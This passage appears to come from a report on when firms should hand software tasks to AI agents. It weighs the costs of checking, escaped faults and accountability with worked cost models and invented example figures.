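| What the system learns does not change quickly | Yes for prediction models, less for agents that read the current code |
| It needs no physical skill | It rarely matters in software |

The biggest change is in the fourth row. In 2017, a task that took hours of planning looked poorly suited to a machine, but an agent has since won ISUCON after running on its own for eight hours.

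*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark based on work from 44 occupations, provides some evidence for the first row. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Newer models may perform better with short instructions, but no model can look up a decision that the shop hasn't made.

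Clear goals and feedback have, if anything, become more important. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected machines to take over even creative tasks when people could specify what a good solution was and a simulator could score candidates. Their example was a heat exchanger that software had designed. The streetlight controller also fits this description, as do the later contest programs and rebuilt programs. They also expected people to spend more of their effort defining goals.

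Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and a colleague later applied the approach to whole occupations. They scored every task in the O*NET database using a version with 23 criteria, which is described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*. These scores help compare occupations, but a firm can't use them to decide whether to automate work on its own tax software, because they don't show whether that software has good tests.

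### How much time people have to step in

Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar (2018) were more concerned with what could go wrong. In *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering*, they classified each use of AI in three ways.

The first consideration is where the AI acts. It may support the development process without changing the code, for example by estimating how serious a bug is. It may also write or change the product's code, or change the system while customers are using it. A neural network that controls a town's streetlights belongs to the second group if it is trained once and then installed as part of the product. If it kept adjusting itself while the lamps were running, it would belong to the third.

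The second is how much the AI decides by itself, which Feldt and colleagues rated on a ten-level scale of automation like the one described earlier. The third is the type of AI, such as a neural network or an evolutionary search.

They argued that risk rises as the AI acts closer to the running system and as it decides more on its own, because people then have less time to notice a mistake and undo it. They advised firms new to a technology to start where both risks are low and extend its use as they gain experience.

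This is still good advice for coding agents. An agent that changes the live payment system can do far more damage before somebody corrects it than one that sorts bug reports. The type of AI is now less useful for telling tools apart, since most coding tools use the same kind of neural network. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone can read and test the result. Feldt and colleagues considered neural networks riskier than methods that produce short rules people can inspect, but language models often produce code that people can inspect too. *Cross-Functional AI Task Forces (X-FAITs) for AI Transformation of Software Organizations* (2025) notes that the scheme predates most generative AI and gives no specific guidance on it.

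The evidence for the scheme is thin. Feldt and colleagues used it to classify 15 workshop papers, 12 of which applied AI to the development process. This shows that people can use the categories, but not that projects rated "high risk" fail more often. They also acknowledged that giving an AI the final say might sometimes be safer than giving it to a person, and that a highly automated decision may do little harm if the rest of the system limits its effects.

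Judgements about what can be automated can quickly become outdated. *Augmenting software engineering with AI* (2024), a later classification, called full automation "rather unrealistic" for complex, industrial-scale software. Two years later, agents were finishing well-specified programs on their own, although they still could not fully rebuild the largest programs in Epoch AI's tests.

### The cost of finding out

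None of these methods puts a number on checking. Patwardhan and colleagues did so for 220 of their tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task, while GPT-5 needed about four and a half, which made it roughly 90 times as fast. But reviewing a result took an expert 109 minutes, and reviewers preferred GPT-5's result to the human one only 39 per cent of the time. If an expert reviews every result and redoes the other 61 per cent, the average task takes

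$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}.$$

The expert is then only 1.12 times as fast as before.

That estimate understates the model's usefulness, because reviewers considered many of the losing results usable, just not as good as the expert's. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the most favourable case. Even if every result were acceptable, running the model and reviewing its work would take 113.5 minutes, so using the model could make the expert at most 3.6 times as fast. A better model can't raise this limit much, but faster review can, and a regular reviewer might be quicker than the people who were timed, since they were grading each task for the first time.

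Lijo also modelled how long a person should spend checking. Suppose a fault is present with probability *q*, and finding it takes κ minutes on average. If the search is equally likely to succeed in every minute, the chance of still having missed the fault after *V* minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes, where *c* is the cost of a missed fault and *R* the cost of repairing one found in time. Another minute of checking is worth it until the expected saving falls to one minute:

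$$\frac{q}{\kappa}\,e^{-V/\kappa}\,(c-R) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \kappa \ln\frac{q\,(c-R)}{\kappa}.$$

With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the right amount of checking is about 12 minutes for a machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, checking is not worth the time.

In each of the first two cases, 0.85 per cent of results go out with a fault. In this model, a more accurate machine saves checking time but doesn't reduce missed faults until its results are good enough to use unchecked. Making faults easier to find reduces missed faults straight away. Real checking is more complicated, because a result can have several faults and some are much harder to see than others.

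A firm also needs evidence before it stops checking. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, it would have to check 352 results of the same kind and find no faults.

Trusting a machine too much can make work look faster while lowering its quality. Lijo had one AI model review 40 short financial briefs written by another, 30 per cent of which contained a planted error. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, no errors remained. When it was told that the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and errors remained in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. This was a small test of one model, and people may respond differently.

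*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically why two similar engineers may use agents very differently. An engineer's best choice is to delegate all tasks of a certain kind if delegating them saves her even a little effort on average, and none if it adds a little. A small difference in how well two engineers spot errors can therefore lead one to delegate all such tasks and the other to delegate none. The quality of work can also fall even when everyone acts rationally, because the engineer and her employer don't bear the same share of the harm from a mistake.

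Two other theoretical papers suggest that checking will become more important. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which gives firms an incentive to use results they haven't checked. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a result nobody can verify cheaply can't replace one that someone takes responsibility for, though better evaluation tools would make this less of an obstacle. For software, those tools include test suites, which a firm can improve itself.

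### A procedure

A firm can combine these ideas in a trial on its own work:

1. **Name the task and what makes a result good.** "Correct faults in the tax calculation" has an identifiable output, but "look after the website" does not. For the tax task, a good result charges the right amount, breaks nothing else and is easy to change next year.
2. **Weight these criteria before seeing any results.** A small change in weights was enough to change the winner on one night of the streetlight experiment. Some criteria, such as security, may work better as a minimum standard than as part of an average.
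3. **Choose the human baseline.** This should be the person who would otherwise do the task, with her usual tools. If she already uses an AI assistant, she should use it in the trial.
4. **Try the machine and engineers on real past tasks.** The firm picks tasks at random, restores the code to its earlier state and hides the eventual solution. Recent tasks are best, because the model is less likely to have seen them. The engineers should not have worked on them before, and the agent should attempt each one several times.
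5. **Score the results by what matters in use.** For most code, that means asking a maintainer whether she would merge it, since she may reject code that passes every test. She should not know who or what wrote it.
6. **Estimate the cost of checking and of missed faults.** Somebody times every review and repair. A second, more thorough review of both sets of results shows what the first one missed, and past incidents show what such faults cost.
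7. **Choose replacement, assistance or neither.** The comparison needs a time for engineers working with the machine as well as for each alone.
8. **Repeat the trial when the model, the harness or the task changes.** New past tasks accumulate all the time, so the firm can keep the sample fresh.

Total hours are a better guide to the results than the average percentage change. Suppose a one-hour task takes an hour and a half with an agent, and a nine-hour task takes six hours. The average change is an 8 per cent increase in time, but the firm has saved two and a half hours out of ten. Lijo recommends using totals for this reason, and found a slowdown of 24 per cent by total hours in METR's 2025 data, compared with the published 19 per cent.

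A firm also can't tell from an average which tasks to automate. Developers in METR's trial did each issue only once, either with AI or without it, so the trial couldn't measure AI's effect on any single issue. Lijo calculated that AI could have helped on anything from 3 to 82 per cent of the issues. A firm should therefore run separate trials for bug fixes, tests and new features if it does enough of each.

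### A cost rule

The final choice can start from a simple comparison of expected costs. The rule below is an illustration with invented figures. It extends the calculation that Patwardhan and colleagues made by adding the cost of missed faults, which they left out. Replacing the engineer is cheaper if

$$a + v + (1-p)h + mL < h + nL.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Cost of instructing and running the machine | 0.3 hours |
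| *v* | Cost of checking its result | 0.7 hours |
| *h* | Cost of an engineer doing the task | 4 hours |
| *p* | Chance that the checker accepts the result | 0.5 or 0.8 |
| *m* | Chance that a fault escapes when the machine goes first | 0.05 |
| *n* | Chance that a fault escapes when an engineer does the task | 0.02 |
| *L* | Loss from an escaped fault | 40 hours |

The engineer's route costs 4 + 0.02 × 40, or 4.8 hours. If the checker accepts half the machine's results, its route costs 0.3 + 0.7 + 2 + 2, or 5.0 hours, so the engineer should do the task. If the checker accepts 80 per cent, the machine's route costs 3.8 hours and wins. The two are equal when

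$$p = \frac{a + v + (m-n)L}{h} = 0.55.$$

The comparison needs a separate figure for an engineer working with an assistant. If that engineer takes 3.2 hours and lets through as many faults as one working alone, the total time, including time lost to faults, is 4.0 hours. Assistance is then the best choice when *p* is 0.5, and replacement is best when *p* is 0.8.

The next table shows how checking changes the result. The engineer's route costs 4.8 hours throughout.

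| How the firm checks | *v* | *m* | Machine's cost, *p* = 0.5 | Machine's cost, *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.7 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Good tests do most of the checking | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| The reviewer skims | 0.1 | 0.10 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| The reviewer takes longer and finds more | 1.5 | 0.02 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Good tests make the machine worth using even if the checker rejects half its results. Skimming also saves 0.6 hours of checking but lets through twice as many faults, so the machine isn't worth using even when *p* is 0.8. More thorough checking takes longer but still reduces the total. A reviewer who skims will probably also accept more results, so a rising acceptance rate isn't always a good sign. The firm should measure *p* and *m* in the same trial, with the same kind of review.

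An engineer who bears only part of the loss may choose differently from her employer. Suppose the firm loses 40 hours to an escaped fault, but she loses only five because other people do most of the cleanup. With *p* at 0.5, she loses 3.25 hours by delegating and 4.1 by doing the task herself. She will delegate, although the firm would be slightly better off if she didn't. Huang and colleagues describe this conflict.

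Two simplifications in the rule could also change the answer. It assumes that an engineer redoes every rejected result from scratch. If she could repair it in an hour instead, the machine's route would take 3.5 hours even with *p* at 0.5. The rule also leaves out review of the engineer's own work. If a colleague spends half an hour reviewing each thing she writes, her route takes 5.3 hours. The machine's route takes slightly less, 5.25 hours, because her work needs that review only in the half of cases where she writes the final version.

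#### How many tasks to try

Twenty past tasks can give a rough estimate of *p*. If the checker accepts 16 of the 20 results, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 per cent, and its lower end is just above the break-even point of 55 per cent.

A firm can learn much less about escaped faults from twenty tasks. Even if a thorough second review finds none, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent. At that rate, the machine's route would take 7.4 hours with *p* at 0.8, far more than the engineer's. The firm can supplement the trial with records of past faults, or plant faults and count how many its reviewers find, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

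It can also calculate how much harm a fault would have to do to change the decision. With *p* at 0.8, the machine saves 2.2 hours of work per task and lets through three more faults per hundred tasks. It is worth using if a fault does less harm than losing 2.2/0.03, or about 73, hours of work. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost. People may find it easier to judge whether a fault would exceed the threshold than to put an exact figure on its harm.

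### Four tasks

The figures in this table are also invented, but they show how the balance differs between tasks. Costs are in hours.

| Task | *a* | *v* | *h* | *p* | *m* | *n* | *L* | Machine | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program with a full test suite | 6 | 4 | 80 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 40 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Writing tests | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
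| Changing security-critical code | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 43.5 | 24.0 |

Designing a system from unclear requirements is missing because nobody can estimate *p* before deciding what an acceptable design would be.

**Porting a program with a full test suite.** This is the best candidate for replacement. The old program supplies the right answers, the tests check them automatically, and an engineer would need weeks to do the work. With these figures, the machine is worth trying if its chance of success is above 12.5 per cent, because a failed attempt takes only ten hours. This threshold assumes that the tests catch failures. Customers may also rely on behaviour that no test covers, so the firm should run the old and new versions side by side on real requests before switching. Somebody should also try making a small change to the new code, since the tests don't measure maintainability.

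**Writing tests.** Whether to automate this task depends on what the test is for. After somebody fixes a known bug, an agent can write a test for it, and the firm can quickly confirm that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new. If this cuts checking from 1.5 hours to 0.3, the machine's total falls to 3.7 hours and replacement becomes the better choice. Tests for a new refund rule also require somebody to decide what the right refund is. EvoSuite's users had the same problem when they had to correct its expected results. Today's agents can read a written rule, which EvoSuite could not, but they can still misread it in the same way in both the code and the tests. Assistance suits this work better. The agent suggests unusual cases, such as a refund on a discounted item bought with a gift card, and an engineer decides the expected amount.

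**Designing a system from unclear requirements.** The firm should not automate this whole task. It fails the test of clear goals and feedback, and a mistake may not show for months. If an unsuitable design would take 400 hours to undo, raising the chance of one by ten percentage points would cancel a saving of 40 hours.

An agent might still help by building three rough versions of the refund page in an afternoon, so that the sales and accounts departments can discuss specific options. Once they agree on a rule, writing the code becomes a separate task, and the firm can apply the procedure to it. Replacement may then make sense for much of the project, even though people made the main decisions.

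**Changing security-critical code.** The size of the possible loss matters most here. The agent saves only half an hour of work per change, so if a fault loses 2,000 hours, the agent must let through no more than one extra fault in 4,000 changes to be worth using. No ordinary trial could establish that. Even showing that the agent's own fault rate is below one in 4,000 would take about 12,000 changes without a fault.

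Wu and colleagues found that agents did poorly on security in deliberately hard tasks, which gives no reason to assume that they are that safe. The test had no human baseline, so it would also be a mistake to assume that people are safe.

It is better to have an engineer make the change and an agent check it for faults, which follows the 1951 report's advice to let machines check people. Suppose the agent's review takes half an hour of the engineer's time and lowers the chance of an escaped fault from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. That saves two hours on average, so using AI makes sense here even though it slows the work down.

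### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every hour as equally valuable, but an hour of review is worth more if changes are already waiting for a reviewer. In the original example with *p* at 0.8, counting each hour of checking as two raises the machine's total from 3.8 to 4.5 hours, still below the engineer's 4.8. Counting it as three raises the total to 5.2 hours, so using the engineer becomes the better choice. A firm with a long review queue should therefore start with tasks that tests can check.

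It also treats each task as separate, although a choice made now can change later figures. If engineers stop writing tax calculations, they may take longer to check them and miss more faults, so *v* and *m* rise. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of developers approving work they no longer understand well enough to judge. The firm could check for this by occasionally planting a fault to see whether reviewers still find it. Tangled code also makes later changes more expensive. If the firm can estimate that extra work, it can add it to the machine's side of the comparison.

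Accountability is harder to express in hours. Someone has to explain a wrong refund to a customer or a regulator, and neither is likely to be satisfied that the agent was cheaper on average. The firm should name that person before it automates the task, and give them enough time and authority to reject the result. If nobody is willing to take responsibility for the machine's work, the firm has probably underestimated *v* or *L*.

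A loss the firm could not survive can also look small in an average. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 100,000 hours adds only ten expected hours, but a loss that large might bankrupt a small company. For such a task, the firm should first limit the damage, for example by releasing the change to 1 per cent of customers and making it easy to undo, and only then compare the expected hours.
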